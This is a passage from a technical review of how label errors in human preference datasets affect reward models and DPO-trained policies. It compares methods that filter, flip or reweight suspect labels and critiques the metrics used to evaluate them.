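| 0% | 81.4% | 83.4% | 86.2% | 86.7% | 87.2% | 86.5% |
| 20% | 81.4% | 82.5% | 84.0% | 86.0% | 86.6% | 87.2% |
| 50% | 81.4% | 53.0% | 51.7% | 50.6% | 49.9% | 49.9% |

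With 20% of the labels flipped, the model learned more slowly but reached the same peak accuracy. It already judged 81% of pairs correctly before this training, so training on the labels had to add only about six percentage points. A scalar reward model starts with an untrained output layer and learns its whole ranking from the preference labels, which may be why label errors hurt the Bradley-Terry model earlier.

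When half the labels were flipped, the ordinary generative model lost nearly all of its initial ability within 32 steps. PaTaRM also dropped at first but then partly recovered, which the paper attributes to its averaging over several assessments. Labels that are half flipped are random and cannot teach a model which answers are better, so the recovery must draw on knowledge the model had before the noisy training. The recovery is a useful property of the training method, but it does not show that such labels are harmless.

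### From added errors to real ones

All of these experiments start from data that already contains errors and add more. A filter removes errors instead, which may have a smaller effect. In Wu's results, DeBERTa lost 0.9 points from the first 10% of flips, 1.6 from the next 10% and 2.0 from the next. If this pattern continues below the existing noise level, removing an error will improve the model less than adding one harms it.

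A rough calculation suggests how much correcting the labels could help. If nobody honestly disagreed, the 63% agreement would suggest that a quarter of the HH-RLHF labels are random errors. Correcting them all would then be the reverse of adding 25% flips, which lowered DeBERTa's accuracy by about 3.5 points. Because additional information usually brings diminishing returns, a perfect correction would probably raise measured accuracy by no more than that. Deleting the wrong pairs would help slightly less, because it also shrinks the dataset. The gain would still be worthwhile, since 3.5 points measured on noisy test labels could represent a true improvement of about 7.

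The calculation fails if the real errors follow a pattern. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), which studies policies trained directly on preference pairs, tests both random flips and length-dependent flips that favour shorter answers. More data averages out random flips but not a length bias, so removing biased labels could improve a reward model more than experiments with random flips suggest. Measured accuracy might not show the improvement if the test labels share the bias.

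A researcher who adds errors knows which labels were flipped, but a filter has to find the errors, and it deletes some correct labels along with them. Flipping 30% of the labels shows how much those errors lower the reward model's accuracy, but whether a filter could recover the loss depends on which pairs it would remove.

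## Experiments that filter suspect labels and retrain the reward model

Filtering has raised a reward model's accuracy by several points in some experiments and made no difference in others. It also tends to widen reward gaps, but researchers have rarely checked whether the wider gaps fit people's preferences better. Most methods find suspect labels with a reward model trained on those same labels. Such a filter can make the next model more confident even when the removed labels were right.

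### Ten models vote on each label

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different random order. For every training pair, they averaged the ten reward gaps and called the result its preference strength. This average was negative for about 25% of the pairs, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected answer higher, even though all ten had trained on those pairs.

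In one pair with a strength of −5.86, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test. The chosen answer is "That's a tough one", and the rejected answer is a paragraph of sensible advice. In another pair, with a strength of almost zero, a user wants a running routine, and the two answers are nearly identical questions.

To check the measure, the team had GPT-4 label the validation pairs and sorted the pairs by strength into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with 96% of the original labels in the highest group, 54% in the group nearest zero and 16% in the lowest group.

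The team then sorted the training pairs by strength, divided them into ten equal parts and trained a separate reward model on each part. On a validation set that GPT-4 had cleaned, the models trained on the two lowest tenths ranked fewer than half of the pairs correctly. Models trained on the next two tenths ranked about 50% correctly, and those trained on the remaining six were useful. When the team flipped the labels in the two lowest tenths and retrained, accuracy improved.

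That improvement is weaker evidence of wrong labels than it looks, because the Bradley-Terry loss treats the two answers symmetrically. A model trained on reversed labels learns roughly the reversed ranking, so an accuracy of 40% becomes about 60%. An accuracy below 50% doesn't prove that the labels were wrong either. Votes from a consistent minority, such as people who prefer short answers, would also end up in the lowest tenths, and a model trained only on those votes would predict everyone else's poorly. GPT-4's 16% agreement is better evidence of real errors, although GPT-4 may share some of the ten models' biases.

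Wang and colleagues also tried soft labels and an adaptive margin, which both keep every pair and the direction of its preference. The adaptive margin requires a wider reward gap for pairs with stronger preferences. On the 10% of pairs with the strongest preferences, soft labels helped considerably, but margins helped only a little because the gaps there were already wide. Their printed formula puts the margin outside the logistic function, where it would be a constant with no effect on training. This is presumably a misprint, since the Llama 2 loss they build on has the margin inside.

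A follow-up by Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, combined the treatments in a single loss. The training target for each pair becomes $\sigma(\hat\mu)$, where $\hat\mu$ is the pair's preference strength. The pair about studying gets a target of 0.3%, which amounts to flipping its label, and the pair about running gets 50%. The loss is lowest when the new model's gap equals $\hat\mu$, so the new model learns to reproduce the ensemble's gaps, even if they are too wide or too narrow.

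### Why flipping helped Wang and hurt Wu

Wu's experiment with deliberate label errors seems to contradict this. Flipping the 30% of HH-RLHF labels with the lowest margins almost eliminated the mean reward gap, while flipping those with the highest margins left most of it.

Different definitions could explain part of the conflict. Wang and colleagues use a signed gap, so their lowest fifth contains pairs where the ensemble scores the rejected response higher, and flipping those labels makes them agree with the ensemble. Wu does not define the margin. If it is the absolute size of the gap, Wu flipped pairs with nearly equal scores, which would explain why flipping did not help.

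Flipping labels with strengths near zero would not explain the damage. In Wang and colleagues' data, GPT-4 agreed with 54% of the labels nearest zero, so flipping them would lower agreement only to 46%. A model trained on the pairs with strengths around zero also learned almost nothing, so reversed labels would have little to undo.

Errors in the test labels do not explain the conflict either. Wu tested on the original HH-RLHF labels, and errors in them could hide a real improvement and make the mean gap look smaller. But if a model separates every test pair by 2 points and a third of the test labels contradict its ranking, the mean gap is still 0.67, well above zero. Wu also found that the model trained on flipped low-margin labels ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the clean model. That comparison uses no test labels, so errors in them cannot have produced the 40% figure.

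The training sets also differed. Wang and colleagues flipped the labels on a tenth of the data and trained on that tenth alone, while Wu kept the other 70% in the training set, which should have made Wu's model more stable. Wang and colleagues' result is the safer guide for choosing what to filter, because GPT-4's labels support it and nothing in either design explains Wu's result.

### Dropping the close calls

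Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, train an initial reward model on all the data, then keep the pairs with the largest absolute reward gaps. Because the absolute gap ignores direction, a pair stays in the data even if the model scores the rejected response far above the chosen one.

They justify the filter by comparing two losses. Let $p$ be the chance that people prefer the chosen answer, and $\Delta$ the reward gap. Training on one label per pair uses the loss $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$. If many people labelled the pair, the average loss would be $-p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log(1-\sigma(\Delta))$. The two differ by $(1-p)\Delta$, and Lin and colleagues give the mean squared difference over a dataset as

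$$\left[\operatorname{Var}(p) + (\mathbb{E}[p]-1)^2\right]\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2].$$

They conclude that the best training data has a high average $p$ and little variation in $p$. Keeping the pairs with the widest gaps should provide both.

The bracket equals $\mathbb{E}[(1-p)^2]$, so the formula multiplies two averages where the derivation calls for the average of a product, $\mathbb{E}[(1-p)^2\Delta^2]$. That step is valid if $p$ and $\Delta$ are independent, but the paper itself sets $p = \sigma(\Delta)$. With that substitution, the squared difference for a single pair is

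$$\left(\frac{\Delta}{1+e^{\Delta}}\right)^2.$$

A pair's contribution to the error that the filter is supposed to reduce is zero for a tie, peaks at 0.078 when the gap is 1.28, and falls to 0.005 at a gap of 4, so the closest pairs contribute almost nothing. The derivation assumes that the recorded label is always the majority's choice. If minority votes appear at their natural rate, the one-label loss already equals the many-label loss on average.

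Lin and colleagues set aside 40,000 of the 160,000 HH-RLHF training pairs for reinforcement learning and used the other 120,000 for reward models. Filtering kept between 40% and 90% of those 120,000 pairs, always with the same mix of helpfulness and harmlessness pairs. They also trained control models on random subsets of equal size. The test set was 1,000 pairs with their original labels.

Reward models trained on filtered and random subsets had similar accuracy. But as the training set shrank, what the paper calls calibrated accuracy rose for the filtered subsets and fell for the random ones.

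Calibrated accuracy is the mean probability the model gives to the recorded label, computed by averaging $\sigma(\Delta)$ over the test pairs. Despite its name, it does not measure calibration. In the calibration section's ten-pair example, doubling the reward gaps raises calibrated accuracy from 65% to 68%, while log loss worsens from 0.66 to 0.96. If a model ranks most pairs correctly, wider gaps usually raise its calibrated accuracy, whether or not the extra width is justified.

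The filter did find less reliable labels. GPT-4 judged 512 of the training pairs twelve times each. Its verdicts matched 83% of the original labels in the fifth of pairs with the widest gaps, but fewer than half in the fifth with the narrowest. When Lin and colleagues reversed the filter and kept the pairs with the narrowest gaps, the models trained on them scored below 50%, whereas near-ties alone should give about 50%. This may be because the initial model had trained on the same pairs. Training pulls a contradicted label's gap up from a negative value towards zero, so some of the pairs with small gaps would then be mislabelled rather than close.

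Policies trained with the filtered reward models also did better. With Llama 2, the best filtered version beat the dataset's chosen answers in 90% of GPT-4's comparisons, against 80% for both the full data and the best random subset. Mistral 7B reached 75% with filtering, 64% with the full data and 69% with its best random subset. The filtered and random-subset figures are each method's best result across several subset sizes, so they overstate how well both methods perform. Wider reward gaps also act like a weaker penalty on drifting from the starting policy. If the team kept the penalty's weight fixed, some of the improvement may have come from stronger optimisation rather than a more accurate reward model.

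### Wider gaps without better labels

Using a reward model to filter its own training data tends to reinforce what it already predicts. Suppose that in 1,000 similar pairs, 800 labels favour the tidier answer and 200 favour the other. A model trained on them learns a reward gap of $\ln 4 = 1.39$. If a filter then deletes 100 of the 200 labels that contradict the model, the remaining split is 8 to 1, and a retrained model learns a gap of $\ln 8 = 2.08$.

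This widening happens whether the deleted labels were right or wrong. In one version of the example, all the labels are correct, and people prefer the tidier answer 80% of the time. In another, people prefer it 89% of the time, and randomly flipping about 11% of the labels produced the 80–20 split. The table shows the models' scores on new, error-free labels that people gave independently.

| What caused the 80–20 split | Reward gap | Accuracy | Calibrated accuracy | Log loss |
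|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest disagreement | 1.39 → 2.08 | 80% → 80% | 68% → 73% | 0.50 → 0.53 |
| Honest disagreement plus random flips | 1.39 → 2.08 | 89% → 89% | 73% → 80% | 0.38 → 0.35 |

Both the harmful filter and the useful one raise the reward gap and calibrated accuracy but leave accuracy unchanged. Only log loss distinguishes them, because it penalises confidence that the new labels do not support.

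A team can avoid this circularity by comparing the log loss of reward models trained with and without filtering on pairs that did not pass through the filter and were labelled by people who did not label the training data. If the difference disappears after temperature scaling, the filter changed only the overall scale of the reward gaps, and temperature scaling alone would have given the same benefit without deleting any data.

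Wang and colleagues trained ten models on the same labels, changing only the order of the data. Averaging the models cancels random differences between training runs but not a bias they all share, so using several models does not by itself solve the problem of judging labels with models trained on them.

Their results also include something close to the log-loss test, with GPT-4 judging the comparisons instead of independent people. When they trained on the tenth of the data with the strongest preferences, the training loss quickly approached zero while the validation loss rose. Most of those labels were probably right, since GPT-4 agreed with 96% of the labels in the strongest validation group. A nearly error-free dataset can still produce an overconfident reward model if it contains only easy, one-sided comparisons.

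### Two models filter for each other

In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang and colleagues address the circularity by training two reward models side by side. In each batch, each model selects the pairs on which its loss is lowest, and the other model trains on only those pairs for that step. The method, collaborative reward modelling, also sorts the data at the start of each epoch so that pairs with the widest reward gaps come first.

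The experiments used Llama 3.2 models with 3 billion parameters. The method dropped 20% of each batch when no labels or 20% of labels were deliberately flipped, and 30% when 40% were flipped. The next table gives accuracy on RewardBench for models trained on HH-RLHF. The corrected loss, from Chowdhury and colleagues, removes the average effect of random flips, and the conservative loss is the variant that guards against overconfidence.

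| Training method | Drops pairs | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | no | 66.5% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| Conservative loss | no | 69.8% | 69.3% | 57.2% |
| Corrected loss | no | 74.0% | 69.2% | 62.8% |
| Widest gaps first, one model | no | 73.7% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| One model filters for itself | yes | 71.2% | 70.4% | 67.6% |
| Two models filter for each other, no sorting | yes | 75.1% | 74.1% | 72.3% |
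| Full method | yes | 77.6% | 76.2% | 74.4% |

The full method beats standard training by 10 to 11 points, but filtering does not account for all of the gain. Sorting the data without dropping any pairs gives a 7-point gain, and mutual filtering without sorting gives about 8. Adding the filter to sorted data gives another 3 to 4 points.

A model that filters its own labels gains less than two models that filter for each other, which supports Zhang and colleagues' concern about self-confirmation. Self-filtering still beats standard training at every noise level. Averaging alone does not explain the advantage of using two models, since an ensemble of two independently trained reward models reached only 68.8%.

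Keeping every pair under the corrected loss works nearly as well as mutual filtering without added errors, but it does worse than standard training at a flip rate of 40%. The correction becomes unstable at high flip rates. With an assumed flip rate of 40%, it multiplies the loss on the recorded label by 3 and subtracts twice the loss on the reversed label, which greatly amplifies chance variation.

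The gains look smaller on test pairs from the training dataset. With no added errors, the full method scored 72.4% on HH-RLHF's original test labels, against 68.1% for standard training. That 4.3-point gain is somewhat larger than the 3.5 points that perfectly correcting random errors might add, going by Wu's results, and some of it probably comes from the sorting. On UltraFeedback, the gain was one point, and the corrected loss did just as well without dropping any pairs (73.7%, against 73.6% for the full method).

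The result also depends on how much the filter removes. With 40% of labels flipped, dropping 30% of each batch gave 74.4% on RewardBench, but dropping 40% gave only 69.8%, even though that matched the share of flipped labels. Even a good filter discards correct labels. In this setting, 17% of the pairs in the highest-loss 40% had kept their original labels.

Zhang and colleagues report accuracy but not the mean reward gap or a calibration measure on test pairs. They show that losses on flipped and unflipped pairs separate more clearly than under standard training. But a model trained mainly on pairs whose labels already match its ranking could show this separation without being well calibrated.

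### Dropping labels or correcting the loss

Two methods from 2026 allow a more direct comparison between filtering and keeping all the data, though for ratings of single answers rather than pairs. One of them, SelectiveRM, introduced by Pan and colleagues, uses optimal transport, which matches two sets of points so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. SelectiveRM matches labelled answers with the model's predictions for answers in the same batch. The mismatch is larger when the texts differ in meaning and when the label differs from the prediction. The algorithm finds the matches with the smallest total mismatch that cover a set share of the batch, such as 80%, and unmatched labels do not affect that training step.

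A label is thus suspect if it conflicts with predictions for similar answers. This catches isolated mistakes, but if annotators consistently overrate long answers, the labels for similar answers share that bias and a wrong label looks normal. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when errors follow a consistent pattern.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, keep every label and change the loss. They assume that the team has a small set of verified labels, 5% of the training data in their experiments. A small network estimates two error rates for each answer: $\mu$, the chance that a good answer received a bad label, and $\nu$, the chance of the reverse. For a recorded label $r$ of 0 or 1, the estimated true label is

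$$\frac{r-\nu}{1-\mu-\nu}.$$

With $\mu = 0.2$ and $\nu = 0.1$, a recorded 1 becomes 1.29 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.14. Neither is a possible label, but the corrected labels average to the right value over many similar answers. The network learns the error rates by making the corrected labels resemble the verified labels on similar answers. CleanRM then trains the reward model with a loss that uses those rates. If the rates are correct, this loss equals the clean loss on average.

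To compare the methods, Pan, Yang and colleagues turned ratings into good or bad labels, then flipped training labels at rates that varied from answer to answer and left the test labels unchanged. The table gives the mean squared error, which for binary labels is the Brier score if the model outputs probabilities. The first row is the score of a model that always predicts the share of good answers, calculated here from the paper's other figures.

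| Method | Drops labels | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant prediction | – | 0.090 | 0.198 | 0.247 |
| Ordinary training | no | 0.107 | 0.122 | 0.086 |
| Two networks filter for each other | yes | 0.090 | 0.117 | 0.078 |
| Corrected loss, one error rate for all answers | no | 0.081 | 0.114 | 0.077 |
| SelectiveRM | yes | 0.065 | 0.107 | 0.057 |
| CleanRM | no | 0.059 | 0.102 | 0.049 |

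SelectiveRM beats a correction that assumes a single error rate, but mutual filtering does worse than that correction on all three datasets. Correction outperforms filtering when it has an error rate for each answer. Unlike SelectiveRM, CleanRM has the advantage of verified labels, but these labels alone are not enough to beat SelectiveRM. The best competing method that also used them scored 0.064 on HelpSteer and 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF, about the same as SelectiveRM.

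Mutual filtering helps much less here than in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. The version in the table is co-teaching, an older method that Zhang and colleagues describe as closely related to theirs but without the sorting. They flipped labels uniformly, while the flips here depend on the answer, so the two networks may have learned the same errors and failed to filter out each other's mistakes. The comparison is loose because the two studies also differ in models, data and labels.

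The flips may make CleanRM's task easier than real errors would. A reward model's predictions set each label's probability of being flipped, so the error rates were a smooth function of features that CleanRM can extract from the same kind of model. Errors from tired or careless annotators may not depend on the text in this way.

SelectiveRM's gain comes partly from its matching procedure and partly from dropping labels. In the original paper's experiments on HelpSteer, the matching procedure lowered the squared error from 0.083 to 0.067 while using every label, and also leaving some out lowered it only to 0.063. On UltraFeedback, most of the gain came from leaving labels out.

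The papers also report mean absolute error, which can rank the methods differently. On HelpSteer, CleanRM has a lower squared error than SelectiveRM but a higher absolute error (0.163 against 0.119). For a label of 0 or 1, the absolute error is one minus the model's probability for the recorded label. The mean absolute error is therefore one minus Lin and colleagues' calibrated accuracy, and it rewards overconfidence in the same way. Squared error does not reward overconfidence, so it is the fairer measure here.

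These squared errors are closer to the log-loss test than most results on preference pairs, because they depend on the size of the predictions and the test labels were unfiltered. However, the original training and test labels came from the same annotation process, so the experiments show recovery from errors that researchers added but provide little evidence about biases already in the labels.

### Checking labels by hand

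To curate the data for Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues had annotators verify a sample of public preference pairs under a written protocol. The annotators had to use a search engine for factual questions and have a language model run the code for programming questions, but they made the final decision. The team used these human-checked pairs only to test its reward models and guide further labelling.

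For each human-checked pair that the current reward model ranked wrongly, the team then retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. They retrieved fewer for pairs the model ranked correctly with confidence. Several language models labelled the retrieved pairs by vote, with human-labelled examples in the prompt and the two answers in random order. The team retrained the reward model on the new labels and repeated the cycle eight times, which produced about a million pairs.

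The team checked tens of millions of further pairs automatically. If the best reward model was confident enough in a pair's existing label, the pair went into the training set without new annotation. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified labels, also took part in the selection. This procedure still favours labels that a model agrees with, so it could widen the final model's reward gaps. But the team had chosen the best model for its accuracy on human-checked pairs rather than its fit to the data it would filter. Filtering is therefore less likely to reinforce the model's errors than when a model filters its own training data.

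The resulting 8-billion-parameter model, based on Qwen3, averaged 79.3% over seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model in the comparison, a 70-billion-parameter model, averaged 73.8%, and the first-generation 8-billion-parameter Skywork model averaged 69.1%. The two Skywork models scored almost the same on the original RewardBench (93.7% and 93.1%), so a team using only that benchmark would have missed most of the improvement.

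These scores do not show how much of the improvement came from removing bad labels. The first generation's dataset had about 80,000 pairs and the second's had 26 million, and the two 8-billion-parameter models started from different language models. Liu and colleagues report that, in further experiments, the quality of the curation contributed to the improvement as well as the scale. They also found that variants of the first-generation 27-billion-parameter model with modified losses or architectures did worse on average than the original, which suggests that better data was a more promising way to improve that model.

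The following table compares the six approaches.

| Approach | How it finds suspects | Treatment | Test labels | Accuracy | Reward gap | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | mean gap of ten models is negative or near zero | flip, soften or add margins | GPT-4-cleaned validation set | rises after flipping | not measured on test pairs | validation loss only |
| Lin and colleagues | small absolute gap | delete | original HH-RLHF | about the same | wider, judging by calibrated accuracy | not measured |
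| Zhang and colleagues | high loss under a second model | leave out of each batch | original datasets and RewardBench | up 1 to 4 points on the original datasets, 2 to 11 on RewardBench, without added flips | not measured | not measured |
| Pan and colleagues, SelectiveRM | label conflicts with predictions for similar answers | leave out of each batch | original ratings | not measured | not applicable to single answers | squared error falls |
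| Pan and colleagues, CleanRM | estimated error rate for each answer | keep all, correct the loss | original ratings | not measured | not applicable to single answers | squared error falls |
| Liu and colleagues | human checks and disagreement with reward models | relabel or select | seven public benchmarks | up 10 points on average, with far more data | not in the benchmark results | not in the benchmark results |

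Only Lin and colleagues compare their filter with random subsets of equal size, and they found no advantage in accuracy. None of the pairwise studies reports log loss on independently human-labelled pairs before and after filtering. In the example of the 80–20 split, this test would need about 500 fresh labels for a roughly 80% chance of detecting whether the filter had helped or harmed. A real filter may have a smaller effect, which would take more labels to detect, but far fewer than the tens of thousands that these methods delete or reweight.

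## Cleaning judged by the language model trained on the data

Teams clean preference data to get a better language model, so several researchers judge a filter by training a model on the cleaned pairs and grading its answers. Most use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model.

### How DPO works

Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023. They started from the best policy under the drift penalty, which, as noted earlier, multiplies each answer's original probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) explains the key step, which is to solve this equation for the reward by taking logarithms:

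$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. It is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it drops out of the reward gap:

$$\Delta = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r \mid x)}.$$

DPO puts this gap into the usual loss, $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$, and trains the policy directly. At $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 2.2 requires the probability of the chosen answer, relative to the rejected one, to grow by a factor of $e^{22}$, or about 3.6 billion. If both answers are 200 tokens (word fragments) long, a 6% increase in the probability of each token in the chosen answer and a 5% decrease for each token in the rejected one is enough.

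Label errors and filtering therefore affect a DPO policy's reward gaps the same way they affect a reward model's. Temperature scaling can narrow a reward model's gaps after training, but a DPO policy's gaps are built into the policy, and the usual correction is to retrain with a larger $\beta$.

### Filtering when the true preferences are known

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), Gao, Alon and Metzler tested DPO on labels with a known share of errors. Their policy, T5-Large, has only 770 million parameters. They used it to generate pairs of Reddit post summaries and pairs of replies to HH-RLHF prompts, then labeled the better answer in each pair with an 11-billion-parameter gold reward model. After corrupting some of the labels and training the policy on them, they used the same gold model to measure how often the trained policy's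 answers beat the starting model's.

Adding ten percentage points of label noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the noise rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, and did harm only when the labels were completely random. A stronger drift penalty did not protect the policy from the noise.

The researchers then removed pairs on which the gold model had little confidence. This did not help against random flips, but it clearly helped when errors were concentrated on close pairs, even though a confidence threshold of 80% removed more than half the data. A threshold of 99% removed too much data and made the policy worse.

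The filter fails against random flips because its confidence depends on the size of the gold reward gap and not on the recorded label, so it deletes flipped and correct pairs at the same rate. A filter that compared the label with the gold model's ranking would have caught every flip, because that ranking defined the correct label. When errors cluster on close pairs, the size of the gap is enough to identify the pairs more likely to be mislabeled. In one dialogue condition with 30% noise overall, every pair that passed the 80% threshold had at most a 21% chance of a wrong label.

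Real filters have to estimate how reliable labels or users are, which can make filtering less effective. *Users as Annotators* (2025) filters whole users by how attentive they seem. In its best setting, a DPO policy beat the baseline 60% of the time without filtering, 64% with it, and 67% when the filter used each user's true attentiveness.

### Thirteen cleaning methods on four datasets

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, introduced PrefCleanBench, which compares 13 cleaning methods on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. For each cleaned dataset, they fine-tuned Llama3-8B on the chosen answers and then trained it with DPO on the pairs. They did the same with the original data and compared the two policies in two ways:

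- The win-tie rate is the share of 200 test prompts on which GPT-4o scores the new policy's answer at least as high as the old policy's. GPT-4o sees each pair of answers in both orders, and its scores are averaged.
- The average reward is the mean score that a gold reward model gives to a policy's answers.

Neither measures the accuracy or calibration of a reward model. A DPO policy implies a reward for every answer, so Yeh and Li could have tested how well these rewards rank the answers in held-out pairs, but the benchmark scores only the text the policy generates.

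Two of the methods use GPT-4o to judge which answer is better. Six use reward models. Of these, two apply the reward-gap filter of Wang and colleagues, and four use a committee of six public reward models and act on a pair either when all six score the rejected answer above the chosen one or when at least four do. Two methods ignore the labels and keep only 6,000 prompts, chosen for complexity or variety using automatic topic tags. The last three use instruction-following difficulty, a measure of how much the prompt helps a language model predict the answer.

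The table gives the average reward, with the win-tie rate in brackets.

| Method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 (49%) | 4.19 (67.5%) | 6.93 (73%) | 5.66 (47%) |
| GPT-4o, flip | 5.77 (57%) | 3.99 (58.5%) | 5.75 (62.5%) | 5.30 (51.5%) |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 (68%) | 3.89 (68%) | 6.48 (66.5%) | 6.53 (63.5%) |
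| Reward gap, flip | 5.25 (52%) | 4.11 (69%) | 6.13 (64.5%) | 5.21 (46.5%) |
| All six models, remove | 6.28 (61.5%) | 4.05 (63%) | 3.27 (52.5%) | 5.21 (52%) |
| All six models, flip | 6.84 (62.5%) | 4.02 (63%) | 3.20 (55.5%) | 5.37 (42%) |
| Majority of six, remove | 7.29 (70.5%) | 4.25 (65%) | 8.48 (77%) | 6.83 (75%) |
| Majority of six, flip | 7.01 (69.5%) | 4.03 (63.5%) | 3.18 (55%) | 5.46 (49.5%) |
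| Complex prompts only | 6.72 (76%) | 4.00 (63.5%) | 7.03 (78%) | 6.52 (55%) |
| Varied prompts only | 6.77 (69.5%) | 3.91 (63.5%) | 7.17 (71%) | 6.68 (62.5%) |
| Difficulty of chosen answer, remove | 3.97 (38.5%) | 3.84 (58%) | 6.24 (67.5%) | 5.83 (53%) |
| Difficulty gap, remove | 5.82 (73%) | 3.99 (69%) | 7.11 (77%) | 6.75 (65%) |
| Difficulty gap, flip | 5.33 (56.5%) | 4.07 (65%) | 5.23 (66%) | 5.50 (47.5%) |

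Removing the pairs that a majority of the committee rejects gives the highest average reward on all four datasets. It also needs fairly little compute, since scoring all of HH-RLHF took less than six hours on four GPUs.

Five of the methods have both a removal and a flipping version, giving 20 comparisons across the datasets. Removal has a higher average reward than flipping in 16 of them. Flipping is usually worse than no cleaning, with a lower reward in 17 of the 20 cases, while removal beats no cleaning in 13. Yeh and Li explain that flipping cannot repair a pair with two harmful answers or an unclear prompt.

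HH-RLHF is a partial exception, because flipping the labels that the committee rejects raised the reward from 6.00 to about 7. This fits the evidence from GPT-4 that many HH-RLHF labels are wrong.

### Two scores that disagree

Cleaning looks much better by the win-tie rate than by the average reward. Of the 52 win-tie rates in the table, 45 are above 50%, but only 22 of the 52 average rewards are higher than without cleaning, three of them by less than 0.03. On UltraFeedback, all 13 methods have win-tie rates of 58% or more, yet ten lowered the average reward.

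Much of this comes from counting ties as successes. If two equally good policies tie on a share $t$ of the prompts, the win-tie rate is $0.5 + t/2$. Yeh and Li do not report ties separately, but *Less Data, Better Alignment* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) does for other policies, and GPT-4o called 18% to 23% of those comparisons ties. At a tie rate of 20%, equal policies would score 60%. With 200 prompts the standard error is about three percentage points, so a rate would have to exceed roughly 67% to show clearly that one policy is better, and only 17 of the 52 rates do.

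Some of the win-tie rates also benefited from selection. Yeh and Li tried the reward-gap and difficulty-gap methods at four strengths, removing or flipping 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the pairs, and put the best result in the main table. For removal, the result they chose has the highest win-tie rate of the four in seven of eight cases. Choosing the best of four equally good policies would raise the rate by up to about three points by chance.

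They conclude that the best filtering rate is between 20% and 30%, which they note is close to the amount of noise in HH-RLHF. The average rewards don't support this well. Of the eight combinations of removal method and dataset, four had their highest reward at 10%, one at 20%, two at 30% and one at 40%. On UltraFeedback, the reward fell as the reward-gap filter removed more data, from 4.11 without cleaning to 3.99 at a rate of 10% and 3.73 at 40%.

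The average reward may favor the best filter, the committee, because the committee and the judge are both built from reward models. According to the judge's Hugging Face page, its developers built it on a Skywork reward model and trained it on HelpSteer2, one of the four benchmark datasets. The committee includes another Skywork model. If these models tend to score the same kinds of answers highly, the committee removes pairs that go against that tendency, and the judge gives higher scores to answers from the language model trained on the remaining pairs.

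Preferences shared by the judge and the filter are unlikely to explain the whole result. GPT-4o, which is not on the committee, gave majority removal win-tie rates of 65% to 77%, among the better ones. GPT-4o also filtered data with the same scoring prompt it used as a judge, yet it gave its own filter win-tie rates of only 49% on HH-RLHF and 47% on HelpSteer2.

Yeh and Li repeated the scoring with two other reward models. Majority removal beat no cleaning in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was on UltraFeedback, where one of the two models, QRM, scored all 13 cleaned versions below the original. The gain from 4.11 to 4.25 on that dataset is therefore doubtful.

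On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the pairs that all six models rejected lowered the average reward from 6.32 to 3.27, but removing every pair that a majority rejected, which includes those same pairs, raised it to 8.48. On HelpSteer2, the reward fell to 5.21 with the first method and rose to 6.83 with the second. This is hard to explain by bad labels alone, because the unanimously rejected pairs should be the safest to remove. Yeh and Li don't report the spread across repeated training runs, so chance variation between runs may be larger than many of the differences in the table.

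### Other algorithms and base models

The best method, majority removal, also worked in many other settings, so chance is a poor explanation for its overall record. Yeh and Li tested it with eight training algorithms, including DPO, and it raised the average reward in 30 of 32 combinations of algorithm and dataset. The exceptions were KTO on PKU-SafeRLHF and CPO on HelpSteer2. In the CPO case, the average reward fell from 6.92 to 4.31 although the win-tie rate was 70.5%, so at least one of the two scores must be misleading.

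With an algorithm called ORPO, majority removal raised the reward on UltraFeedback from 4.04 to 6.51. This gain is seven times the next largest on that dataset and looks too large, so someone should rerun the experiment before relying on the result.

One of the eight algorithms is the corrected loss of Chowdhury and colleagues, which accounts for randomly flipped labels without deleting any data. Majority removal improved its results on all four datasets, by 0.13 to 1.15. On the uncleaned data, the corrected loss scored lower than ordinary DPO every time. Real label errors may not be uniform enough for a correction that assumes a single flip rate.

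Tests on five base models give fairly strong evidence that filtering helps on two datasets, but only weak evidence on two others. Majority removal raised the reward for all five models on HH-RLHF, by 0.7 to 1.4, and on PKU-SafeRLHF, by 1.4 to 2.7. On UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, it raised the reward in only five of ten cases, and one of those gains was just 0.004.

### Bad prompts and the missing control

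Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee majority had rejected and 50 that it had kept. The kept pairs tended to have clear instructions or specific questions. Many rejected pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. Language models answer these with generic or invented text, and the two responses differ little in quality.

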